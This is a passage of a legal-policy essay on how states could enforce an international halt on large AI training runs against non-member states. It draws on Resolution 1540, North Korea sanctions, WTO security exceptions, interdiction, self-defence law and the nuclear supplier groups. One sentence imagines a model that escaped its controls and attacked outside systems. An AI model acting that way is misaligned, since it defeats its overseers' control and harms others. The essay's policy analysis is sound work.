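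Members would also struggle to use the Court's point about the burden of proof. Nearly every state has joined the main climate treaties, so the Court could treat practice under them as expressing what custom requires. Practice under a halt treaty with a council of two and a few dozen members would not carry the same authority. Each additional member would make the treaty better evidence of what a careful state does, which gives the halting body a legal reason to recruit widely.

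Finally, even if a holdout owed the duty, the members might have nowhere to bring their case. The International Court can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and the Trail arbitrators could rule because Canada had agreed to let them.

### What the Security Council can order

The Security Council does not need a holdout's agreement at the time to act against it. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council decides whether a threat to the peace exists (Article 39) and can order measures short of force, such as cutting off trade and communications (Article 41). Article 25 commits UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. Article 103 gives their Charter obligations priority over other treaties, so a government ordered to stop selling chips to a holdout could not use a trade agreement as an excuse.

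The arrangement still rests on consent, which 193 states gave in general terms when they joined the UN. For the few that have not joined, Article 2(6) requires the UN to ensure that they act according to its principles as far as is necessary for peace. Schweisfurth reads this as a duty on the UN alone. That reading would matter for Taiwan, which is not a UN member.

The Council can also act while experts disagree, because it decides for itself what counts as a threat. A decision needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. In 2014, it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although the outbreak involved no armed attack.

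Binding orders to every state at once are more recent. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, dates the Council's general lawmaking to Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which required all states to act against terrorism. The Council's earlier measures had concerned particular conflicts. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is the closest model for a compute halt.

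### Resolution 1540

In September 2003, US President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists. Existing treaties dealt mainly with governments. The draft required every state to do the following:

- give no support to non-state actors trying to obtain such weapons;
- pass and enforce laws against those attempts;
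- account for and guard sensitive materials, police its borders and control its exports;
- report on its progress to a new committee of the Council.

The five permanent members negotiated the text among themselves for months before the other ten members had much say. Six states outside the Council, including Canada and South Africa, were among those that pressed for an open debate. The Council held it on 22 April 2004, and representatives of more than 50 countries spoke, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported that most delegations supported the substance, but most also had reservations about the Council legislating for other states.

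At the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, doubted that the Council had any right to prescribe national laws. He thought a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes was unfit to oversee disarmament. He accepted that terrorists might one day get such weapons but denied that the danger was imminent enough to justify action under Chapter VII. He also worried that phrases such as "to combat by all means" could excuse the use of force, and that states might have to follow control lists drawn up by groups they did not belong to.

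India's ambassador, V. K. Nambiar, agreed that the danger was urgent but said the Council was taking lawmaking power that the Charter had not given it, and asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" Algeria made the same point about the Charter but was willing to treat the case as exceptional. The Philippines, which later co-sponsored the resolution, said that "those who are bound should be heard." South Africa warned that vague terms could burden hospitals, laboratories and universities.

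Supporters argued that the Council could act quickly. Singapore said that a treaty would be ideal but might take years. Spain openly described the Council as legislating for the whole international community and saw this as a reason to consult widely. New Zealand had reservations about the process but welcomed that the resolution would restrain states that had deliberately stayed outside the weapons treaties. A halting body would need to make this last argument.

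The sponsors revised the draft three times. The main changes, some of them made before the debate, were as follows.

| Complaint | Change to the text |
|---|---|
| States might have to obey treaties they had not joined | Treaty clauses apply only to the parties to each treaty |
| The Council was writing national laws | Each state chooses its own legislation |
| Chapter VII might become a licence for force | A reference to interdiction (stopping suspect shipments) removed at China's request; binding orders grouped together at Pakistan's |
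| The text ignored disarmament | A reference added to the preamble |
| States might have to answer for past conduct | The word "henceforth" added |
| The committee's role was vague | Role clarified; life limited to two years |

Britain and the United States also gave assurances that the resolution did not authorise enforcement, and Britain said enforcement would require a new Council decision.

The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, reported that US officials wanted the vote before May, when Pakistan would take over the Council's presidency. Pakistan voted in favour but warned that it would not accept inspections of its nuclear facilities (UN Security Council, *4956th meeting*, 2004). India had no vote, though the resolution would bind it. Nambiar (2004) had already stated in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the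 Permanent Representative of India* that India would accept neither obligations from treaties it had not signed nor outside standards that infringed its sovereignty.

Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, argued that the Council had begun to legislate, because some of its orders were general and abstract, like a statute, and not tied to one conflict. He counted four such occasions up to 2004, including Resolutions 1373 and 1540. He accepted that the Charter allows the Council to legislate but held that its laws must be necessary for international peace and proportionate to the threat. A temporary order against very large training runs would be easier to defend as necessary and proportionate than one that gave the halting body permanent control of the world's chips.

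A resolution modelled closely on Resolution 1540 would also leave a large gap. It would require governments to stop private companies from training forbidden models, but the American ambassador explained that "non-state actors" in 1540 meant those not authorised by the state. A state that rejected the halt could therefore license its leading AI company and take it outside the rule. For a halt to work, the Security Council would have to limit what governments themselves do or permit, which it chose not to do in 2004.

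Enforcement has also been gentle. By 2012, the Arms Control Association found that the committee did not evaluate states and used "the lightest of touches" to encourage compliance. Many states had nevertheless acted on the resolution. Light enforcement may be tolerable where most governments want the same thing, and few want terrorists to have nuclear weapons. A government that sees AI as its way to become richer or militarily stronger would need more than encouragement to comply with a halt.

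### North Korea, India and the veto

The Council has gone further against a single state. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in January 2003. The Council discussed this in April but took no action. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Council adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII. The Council ordered the country to abandon its nuclear weapons and programme and to comply strictly with the obligations of the treaty's members, and demanded that it retract its withdrawal. Later resolutions, including Resolution 1874 in 2009 and Resolution 2397 in 2017, reinforced these orders and tightened sanctions.

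So the Council can impose a treaty's terms on a state outside the treaty. This is the strongest legal precedent for binding a state that leaves a compute halt, but North Korea never complied and had carried out six nuclear tests by 2017.

Such a delay would be more serious for AI. Almost four years passed between North Korea's withdrawal and the first order to disarm, whereas a state with 40,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The founders of a halt could ask the Council to decide at the outset that any state leaving must keep to the limits for a fixed period. If they waited until a state left, it might finish training a model before the Council ordered it to comply.

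States that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty got milder treatment. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Security Council condemned the tests in Resolution 1172 and called on them to stop their weapons programmes and join the treaty. It did not invoke Chapter VII, and both countries kept their weapons. Israel, which the United States has repeatedly protected with its veto, has never faced a binding order to give up its nuclear programme.

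Each of the five permanent members, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, can veto a Security Council order enforcing a halt, even one against itself. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on Chapter VII measures. If the United States and China led a halt and Russia stayed out, Russia could block any order against its data centres. France could do the same for its AI companies. A smaller state that hosted data centres for a permanent member's firms might hope that member would use its veto to protect it.

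Members could then turn to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. It could recommend that every country stop training large models, or stop supplying any country that kept training them, but no government would be legally bound to comply.

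## Checking which pressure needs no consent

Members of a halt can put pressure on a holdout without anyone's consent as long as they stay within their own rights. The holdout may owe them nothing, but they are also not obliged to supply it with chips. Most of the milder measures on the ladder stay within the members' rights, although trade treaties complicate even a refusal to sell.

### Refusing to sell

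During the 1980s the United States tried to weaken Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. It ended economic aid in 1981, opposed loans from international lenders, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% in 1983 and banned all trade in May 1985. It also armed rebels, the contras, and had mines laid in Nicaraguan ports. Nicaragua sued, conceding that some of the economic measures were lawful on their own but arguing that together they amounted to unlawful intervention.

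In the 1986 *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice defined forbidden intervention as coercion over a choice that a state may make freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. The United States met this definition by arming the contras, but not by withholding aid and trade from Nicaragua. In the Court's view, a state need not keep trading with another unless it has promised to.

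A chip embargo would be harsher in that Nicaragua could look for other buyers for its sugar, whereas a non-member refused by the whole chip supply chain would have no other supplier. That state could argue that such a complete refusal is coercion, and cite the many General Assembly resolutions against economic pressure on developing countries. Those resolutions are not binding, and the Court did not suggest that a lawful refusal becomes unlawful when several states refuse together.

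The United States did lose on a narrower point, involving a friendship and trade treaty it had signed with Nicaragua in 1956. The judges found by twelve votes to three that the embargo broke the treaty, which either side could have ended with a year's notice. Iran relied on a similar treaty in 2018, when the Court ordered the United States to exempt medicine, food and aircraft safety parts from its sanctions. Before starting an embargo, the founders of a halt should check every trade treaty between a member and a likely non-member, and give notice to end any that would prohibit it.

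### The security exception in trade law

They can't so easily leave the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members. Its main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), forbids most export bans and requires each member to treat the others alike. Selling AI chips to some WTO members while refusing others would break both rules unless an exception applied.

The exception, Article XXI, lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*). The action must concern nuclear materials, arms or other goods that supply a military, or be taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations". Article XXI also exempts actions that fulfil UN Charter obligations. The treaty on services contains a nearly identical exception, which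 would matter if members refused to rent out computing power.

A WTO panel first interpreted Article XXI in 2019, in a case about Russian restrictions on traffic from Ukraine to Kazakhstan. From January 2016, Russia had required this road and rail traffic to enter through Belarus under seal. Russia argued that each government decides for itself when the security exception applies, so the panel could not review its claim. China, an interested third country in the case, disagreed but urged the panel to be extremely cautious.

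The panel ruled that the exception is "not totally 'self-judging'", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019). A panel can check whether an emergency exists, but the government can largely decide what its security requires, as long as it acts in good faith and its measures are plausibly connected to the emergency. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had plainly become an emergency. Ukraine would otherwise have had a prima facie claim on at least one of its main points, according to *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2020), a law journal's note on the case.

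The United States invoked the WTO's national security exception to defend its steel and aluminium tariffs in four cases and lost all four in December 2022, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*. The panels did not accept that a worldwide glut of metal was an emergency in international relations.

A halt would fall somewhere between these cases. Members could plausibly claim an emergency if they were in open confrontation with a holdout building a dangerous model. They could also refuse chips meant for its army. A permanent presumption of denial against a hundred peaceful countries with hardly any large clusters would be much harder to defend, especially if it covered the ordinary 28-nanometre chips in MIRI's draft.

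China has challenged American chip controls at the WTO, but no panel has ruled on them. On 12 December 2022 it requested consultations, the compulsory first stage of a WTO dispute, over US limits on advanced chips and chip-making equipment, according to the US trade representative's office (USTR). China argued that Washington had stretched national security too far (Kanth, 2022, in *Trade*). Taiwan asked to join the talks, citing its 26% share of world semiconductor revenue. In its reply, USTR maintained that the WTO cannot review questions of national security. China does not appear to have requested a panel, the next step. In June 2026 its commerce ministry was still accusing the United States of abusing export controls, but at a press briefing rather than through the WTO (Xinhua, *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply*, 2026).

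Even a clear defeat at the WTO might have little effect, because the losing government can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The United States has blocked every attempt to appoint them, and Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports the hundredth block. An appeal therefore stalls the case. Members of a halt could exploit this, but they would be relying on a broken court to protect a rule they wanted others to respect.

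A waiver is a better option for them, and WTO members can grant one by a three-quarters vote. In 2003 the WTO waived its rules for the Kimberley Process, whose participants refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside it, to keep diamonds from financing wars. A halting body could request the same treatment for AI chips. It would need votes from many non-members, which might lead it to narrow the list of banned goods.

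### Rules that follow a chip abroad

An embargo leaks if a company in a non-member state makes chips and sells them to another non-member. The United States already tries to prevent this with its foreign direct product rule, which claims control over some goods made abroad with American technology. Suppose a Chinese company designs an advanced AI chip and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC's plant uses American machines and software, so TSMC needs a US licence to deliver the chip, even though neither company is American and the chip never enters the United States. A company that ignores the rule risks fines and the loss of its American equipment. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for breaking the rule by selling drives to the Chinese firm Huawei.

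International law generally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its citizens and companies do elsewhere. Many governments also accept that a state has some control over foreign conduct that seriously affects its territory or threatens its national security. But a machine has no nationality, so it's debatable whether the United States has authority over everything a machine makes because the machine is of American origin.

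In 1982, President Reagan barred foreign firms from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and European governments rejected the order. The European Community protested that it violated international law, and a Dutch court ordered an American-owned company in the Netherlands to deliver its goods anyway. Reagan lifted the order within five months. Since then more governments have gone along with such rules, but often because their companies depend on American suppliers, so their compliance is weak evidence that they consider the rules lawful.

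Secondary sanctions extend a state's authority further by punishing foreign companies for dealing with a sanctioned country, even when the deal has no connection to the state imposing the sanctions. Since 1996 the European Union has forbidden its companies to comply with certain American sanctions of this type, initially those on Cuba and Iran. Most large European firms still left Iran after the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, because they valued the American market more.

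Supporters describe secondary sanctions as merely a wider embargo, since any state may choose whom it trades with. That defence is fairly good if the penalty is exclusion from the members' own markets, but it fails if a member fines or prosecutes foreigners for what they did entirely abroad.

Members of a halt could avoid most of this dispute with contracts. ASML could sell lithography machines only to buyers who promised not to make AI chips for undeclared customers. By buying one, TSMC would accept that duty whether or not Taiwan was a member. The method works only while members control equipment that chipmakers can't replace, and it doesn't cover machines already installed without such a promise.

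### Watching a non-member and freezing its money

MIRI's draft would let members spy on a non-member only in ways that international law allows. Governments have long accepted photography from space. But the International Court of Justice found that American reconnaissance flights over Nicaragua had violated its sovereignty, so members could not lawfully fly over a non-member's data centre without permission, whatever their reasons. Most states hack for information, though few defend it openly, and states disagree about whether entering a foreign computer without damaging anything breaks the law.

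Members may also stop their own banks from lending to a non-member, but a non-member's central bank reserves are state property, which other governments normally may not freeze. The usual justification for freezing them is the law of countermeasures, which lets a state injured by another's unlawful act suspend some of its obligations to that state until it complies. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian reserves in 2022 in response to an invasion, whereas a holdout that has only trained a large model may have broken no rule. If it had failed in its duty to prevent serious harm abroad, members could try this argument, but lawyers disagree about whether uninjured states may take countermeasures.

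### Seizing chips on the way

In December 2002 American intelligence was tracking the *So San*, a freighter sailing from North Korea towards the Middle East. A Spanish frigate fired warning shots and stopped it in the Arabian Sea on 9 December at Washington's request. Kerr reported in *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles* that the ship showed no flag and that someone had obscured its name. The Spanish boarding party found 15 Scud missiles under the ship's declared cargo of cement.

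Yemen then announced that it had bought the missiles. The United States let the ship go two days after the boarding, following phone calls between Vice President Cheney and Yemen's president, and the missiles reached Yemen on 14 December. The White House said it had authority to stop and search the ship but no clear authority to seize the cargo, because international law did not forbid Yemen to buy missiles from North Korea. Neither country belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, the supplier group for missiles. Politics also mattered, because Yemen was helping the United States against terrorism and promised to buy no more missiles.

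On the high seas, a ship is normally subject only to the state whose flag it flies. Warships may board a ship without nationality, which is why Spain's defence minister cited the missing flag to justify the boarding (PBS 2002). But the ship was registered in Cambodia, and sources differ about whether it was flying the Cambodian flag (Ahlström 2005, *The Proliferation Security Initiative*). Even if the boarding was lawful, that did not make the missiles contraband.

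Members would have an even weaker case for intercepting a shipment of AI chips, because chips are ordinary goods. If one non-member sold chips to another and sent them on a properly registered ship, members could not board the ship without the flag state's consent, let alone keep the cargo.

President Bush responded to the *So San* by announcing the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, which aimed to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. By September, eleven countries had agreed on its principles. They promised to search suspect ships in their own ports and waters, to board ships under their own flags, and to consider letting other participants do so. The initiative gave nobody new powers over states outside it. The United States instead made agreements with states that register many ships, including Liberia and Panama, both in 2004. Under these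 agreements, if the flag state does not answer an American request to board within two hours, the American crew may treat that as consent.

Ahlström counts 13 practice interdictions under the Proliferation Security Initiative by the end of 2004. He notes that Russia joined that year after earlier doubts about its legality, while China still had concerns. The initiative's best-known success came in October 2003, when the German owner of the *BBC China* agreed to divert the ship to Italy, where inspectors removed centrifuge parts meant for Libya's secret nuclear programme. Officials still dispute how much credit the initiative deserves, but consent made the seizure possible.

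Byers (2003) warned in *Policing the Seas and Skies* that Washington would increase international instability if it added a right of pre-emptive self-defence to the scheme. MIRI's draft comes close to including such a right because it lists the seizure of chip clusters among its protective actions.

A halting body could copy the boarding agreements, but they would cover only cargo that travels by sea. A thousand H100s weigh about 16 tonnes in their servers, and one cargo plane could carry them. A member can refuse a flight permission to cross its territory, and in some circumstances order it to land, but it must not fire on a civil aircraft. Smugglers could often choose a route that avoided the members' territory.

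### Sabotage and armed force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The most relevant case of sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that destroyed around a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. No government has formally admitted responsibility. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by international lawyers of how law applies to cyber operations, classifies Stuxnet as a use of force. Using malicious code to burn out a data centre's cooling system would therefore probably be one too.

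Deleting a half-trained model without damaging any equipment is harder to classify. France regards such an intrusion as a violation of sovereignty. Britain said in 2018 that international law has no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, but it accepts the ban on coercive intervention. A holdout could argue that the members were coercing it to change its own technology policy.

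A state may use force only with the Security Council's authority or in self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice required an actual armed attack and a necessary and proportionate response. Other states may use force to help a victim only if it declares that it was attacked and asks for help. The Court held that states have no right to use force together against wrongs that fall short of an armed attack. So even proof that a holdout had breached its duty to prevent harm would not entitle the members to bomb it.

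The Court left open whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. The classic test comes from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and set the boat on fire. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the test and claimed to have met it. Many Western governments still accept striking first on roughly these terms. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states outside the great-power blocs, opposes any reading that widens Article 51.

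On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's nearly finished Osirak reactor. Israel said that Iraq meant to use it for nuclear weapons and that a later raid, on a working reactor, would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. The American ambassador said she voted for the resolution because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Iraq had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, which counted in its favour.

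States disagreed over the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites by Israel and then the United States in June 2025. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had just found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Yet the agency's head said it had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, and American intelligence had reported in March that Iran was not building one. Russia, China and many Muslim-majority states condemned the strikes. The G7 group of rich democracies affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while President Macron of France said the American raids had no legal basis. The Security Council passed no resolution, as the United States could have vetoed one.

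The support for these strikes weakens the claim that governments will always condemn a preventive attack. But most supporters cited the danger of an Iranian bomb and offered little legal argument for attacking so early, so their support is weak evidence that the law has changed. The case also differs from a compute halt because Iran had broken inspection duties it had accepted, while a state that refused to join the halt would have accepted none.

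### Testing MIRI's claim

The draft in *If Anyone Builds It* cites Article 51 and "longstanding precedent", then concludes that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. The *Caroline* is the best precedent for that claim, but Osirak is a strong precedent against it.

The larger difficulty with self-defence is finding an armed attack. Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity deliberately, or as a side effect of pursuing other goals. In either case, the government that allowed the training would have made a terrible mistake that also killed its own people, but it would not have attacked anyone. Self-defence would fit better if a government planned to use its AI to disable another state's armed forces and members had evidence of the plan.

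Necessity is another legal defence, and it does not require an attack. It can excuse a breach of law if the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker wrecked off Cornwall, to burn its leaking oil, and no government protested. Necessity might help members who seized a shipment of chips or froze a holdout's assets. It cannot excuse armed force that Article 2(4) forbids, so it would not cover an air raid on a foreign data centre.

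Both defences depend on imminence. If a holdout with 40,000 H100-equivalents started a two-month training run a hundred times over MIRI's limit, Webster's test would rule out a strike in the first weeks, because members would have time to deliberate, demand inspections and go to the Security Council. Some governments now use a looser test. Britain's attorney general said in 2017 that imminence also depends on how likely and how large the attack is, and on whether there will be another chance to stop it. Members could argue that their last chance comes just before the run finishes, because afterwards the holdout could copy the model to other sites within hours. Israel made much the same argument about Osirak, and the Council still condemned the strike.

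Disagreement among experts is a serious problem even under the looser test. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The result is alarming, but it concerns a future technology in general, and most respondents put the chance lower. Nobody could use it to work out the probability that a particular run would cause a catastrophe.

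In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled against Hungary, which had abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, citing risks to water and wildlife. The Court accepted that a peril far in the future can count as imminent if the delay does not make it less certain, but it found that the dangers were still uncertain and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them.

Even when experts disagree, plausible signs of danger may therefore oblige a holdout to take precautions, but they would not entitle anyone to destroy its data centre. Members would need evidence about the particular project, such as tests showing that an earlier model from the same laboratory had escaped its controls and attacked outside systems. That evidence might establish the danger, but members relying on self-defence would still have to show that an armed attack was coming.

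The table applies these rules to a holdout that has no duty to stop training and has not attacked anyone. The Security Council could authorise any of the measures marked unlawful.

| Measure | Status | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips or equipment | Lawful under custom; disputed under WTO rules | A trade treaty, the security exception or a waiver |
| Resale limits or a switch-off that the buyer accepted | Lawful | The terms of sale |
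| Satellite surveillance | Lawful | Observation from space |
| Reconnaissance flights over its territory | Unlawful | Its consent |
| Hacking to gather information | Disputed | Whether intrusion alone breaches sovereignty |
| Controls on foreign-made chips | Disputed | Whether origin of technology gives authority |
| Secondary sanctions | Disputed | Loss of market access is easier to defend than fines |
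| Freezing central bank reserves | Disputed | An earlier unlawful act, or necessity |
| Seizing chips in a member's port | Lawful under the port state's own laws | Territory, subject to trade treaties |
| Boarding a registered ship on the high seas | Unlawful without consent | The flag state |
| Deleting a model without physical damage | Disputed | Sovereignty and coercion |
| Destroying hardware by cyberattack | Unlawful | The ban on force |
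| Bombing a data centre to prevent a distant danger | Unlawful | The ban on force |
| Striking first against an imminent armed attack | Disputed | Evidence, necessity and proportion |

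## Learning from the nuclear, missile and dual-use supplier groups

Refusing to sell is the broadest pressure that members of a halt could apply to non-members without a special legal excuse. Exporting states have coordinated such refusals for half a century through supplier groups, informal bodies whose members agree on what they will not sell to others. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers rockets and drones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. None of them is a treaty or claims authority over outsiders, yet each has affected what outsiders could buy and build. India is the most useful example because it began outside all three and has since joined two.

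### A treaty duty on sellers

The nuclear group grew out of Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Each party promises not to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to any state the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear power, unless the material will be under safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and record-keeping that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The promise also covers sales to states that never signed, so a state with no duty under the treaty must still accept inspectors if it wants to buy a reactor from a member.

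The treaty did not specify which equipment required safeguards. Between 1971 and 1974, fiftein supplier states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a list and a common set of conditions, partly so that no exporter could win orders by setting weaker ones. The Zangger Committee's history, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), describes its decisions as having no status in international law. When a buyer outside the treaty bought a listed item, safeguards applied only to the supplied items and the plant that used them, so the buyer could keep other plants uninspected.

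On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India called the test a peaceful explosion. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate the treaty. But Canada thought India had betrayed the understanding on which the reactor was supplied, and ended nuclear cooperation with India in 1976.

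Seven governments responded by meeting in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. Meeting outside the treaty allowed them to include France, a major exporter that did not join the treaty until 1992. More suppliers joined over the next three years, and the gathering became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The Nuclear Suppliers' Group dated its guidelines September 1977 but released them only in early 1978, in what *Guidelines for nuclear transfers, the Nuclear Suppliers' Group* (2010) describes as its first public statement. Importing states therefore learned of the rules after fifteen exporters had settled the text. The exporters signed no treaty. Instead, on 11 January 1978, eight governments, including the American, Soviet and French, sent the IAEA similar letters about their nuclear exports, which it reproduced in *Communication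 Received from Certain Member States* (1978).

Before a sale under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, the buyer's government formally assures the seller's government that it will make no nuclear explosives with the goods, accept safeguards, protect the material from theft, and ask permission before passing sensitive items to a third country. The selling country then decides under its own export law. The group does not vote on licences, and it has no secretariat or general budget. The guidelines call for particular caution over enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that can yield material for a bomb.

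### Inspecting everything a buyer has

The guidelines still let a buyer keep uninspected plants, and they covered only nuclear goods. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had run a secret weapons programme using dual-use goods that no list covered. The group, inactive since 1978, resumed work and agreed on two changes at a meeting in Warsaw in 1992.

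The Nuclear Suppliers Group drew up a second list for dual-use goods and added a rule against undercutting. When one member refuses to export a listed dual-use item, it notifies the others, and they do not approve the same transfer without first consulting it. The other change was harder on non-members because it required any state not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all its current and future nuclear activities before a member would agree to a significant new sale from the original list.

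The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. India, Pakistan and Israel therefore counted as non-nuclear-weapon states even if they had nuclear weapons. To buy a power reactor, India would have had to open its weapons plants to inspectors and, in practice, give up its bombs. India had refused to join the treaty, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group treated it as an excluded state.

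India had got round earlier restrictions by changing suppliers. After a 1978 US law ended American fuel deliveries to its Tarapur power station, France took over the supply in 1982. The 1992 rule closed most but not all such routes. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains that Russia and China continued to honour older contracts with India and Pakistan, and that Russia also sold India fuel on safety grounds. India also built its own reactors, though a shortage of domestic uranium limited their power output.

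A halting body would have to choose between the two versions of this rule. Suppose a non-member owns 5,000 H100-equivalents and needs 1,000 of them for its hospitals. If members sell it another 1,000 chips and inspect only those, the hospitals can use the new chips while all 5,000 old ones go to training. The sale would raise the state's training capacity by a quarter, even though nobody misused an imported chip. Requiring inspection of every cluster would prevent this, but a state with a secret military cluster would refuse inspection, and its hospitals would get no new chips.

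### The waiver for India

In July 2005 the United States and India announced plans to cooperate on civil nuclear power. The US government wanted a closer partnership with a large democracy on China's border, and American companies hoped to sell reactors. The plan needed an exception to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule, which any member could block because the group decides by consensus.

India offered to separate its civil plants from its military ones and to put the civil ones, 14 of the 22 reactors it then had or was building, under safeguards. The military plants would stay closed to inspectors. According to an account of the group reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, India also promised to follow the group's guidelines, tighten its export laws, help limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, keep its moratorium on nuclear tests, and work towards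 a treaty ending the production of bomb material.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group met in August 2008 and failed to agree on a waiver for India. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others wanted firmer conditions, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested another weapon. On 5 September India's foreign minister publicly reaffirmed its moratorium on testing, and the next day, after heavy American lobbying, the last objectors gave way. The waiver allows members to sell listed goods to India for use in safeguarded civil plants. It lets them call a meeting if something goes wrong, but does not end trade automatically after a test.

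The waiver did not clearly violate Article III.2, because the goods would go only to inspected plants, and the Zangger Committee had long read the article as requiring nothing more of buyers outside the treaty. But in 1995 the treaty's members had endorsed full safeguards as a condition of new supply. By granting the exception, 45 suppliers went against a political commitment that nearly 180 states had made together, and they did so without consulting the rest.

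In return, inspectors gained access to more Indian reactors, and India accepted export controls it had been free to ignore. But India had stayed outside the treaty, tested weapons in 1974 and 1998, and now received nearly the same civil trade as states that had given up weapons. Critics also argued that imported uranium for the power stations would free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs, the same problem as with the hospital chips. The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* recalls members' concern that the exemption blurred the line between nuclear-armed and other states.

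India's waiver also had limits. In 2011, less than three years after granting it, the group agreed not to transfer enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies*, 2011). India had no vote, and it lost any prospect of buying this technology from members. Pakistan asked for a waiver like India's and never got one.

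### Two applications and a locked door

India could already buy nuclear goods under a waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it needed membership to have a say in the group's rules. It applied to join in May 2016, and Pakistan applied about a week later. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, lists strategic legitimacy and access to advanced technology among India's aims.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's published factors for judging applicants say that an applicant should be able to supply listed goods, follow the guidelines, have effective export controls, and belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent agreement. Members are only asked to "consider" these factors, so they may relax them. India pointed out that France had been a member for years before it joined the treaty. China replied that the group should first agree on terms for all states outside the treaty, which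 would have meant considering Pakistan's application alongside India's.

World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) reports that Nuclear Suppliers Group members met in Seoul in June 2016 and decided only to keep discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China was the main opponent. The News International's *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a Pakistani opinion article, says that Switzerland and Austria also resisted and that Washington had less leverage than in 2008. Pakistan's own bid has had little support outside China, partly because the head of its enrichment programme, A. Q. Khan, had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. If India got in first, it could use the consensus rule to keep Pakistan out permanently.

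Ten years later both applications are still open. The *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, 2025), from the group's July 2025 meeting in Cape Town, did not mention India or any new member. In June 2026 Slovakia was still promising India a "constructive approach" (Tribune, *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*, 2026). The group had 48 member governments in May 2026, according to its slides for a treaty conference that month (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

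### A line at 300 kilometres

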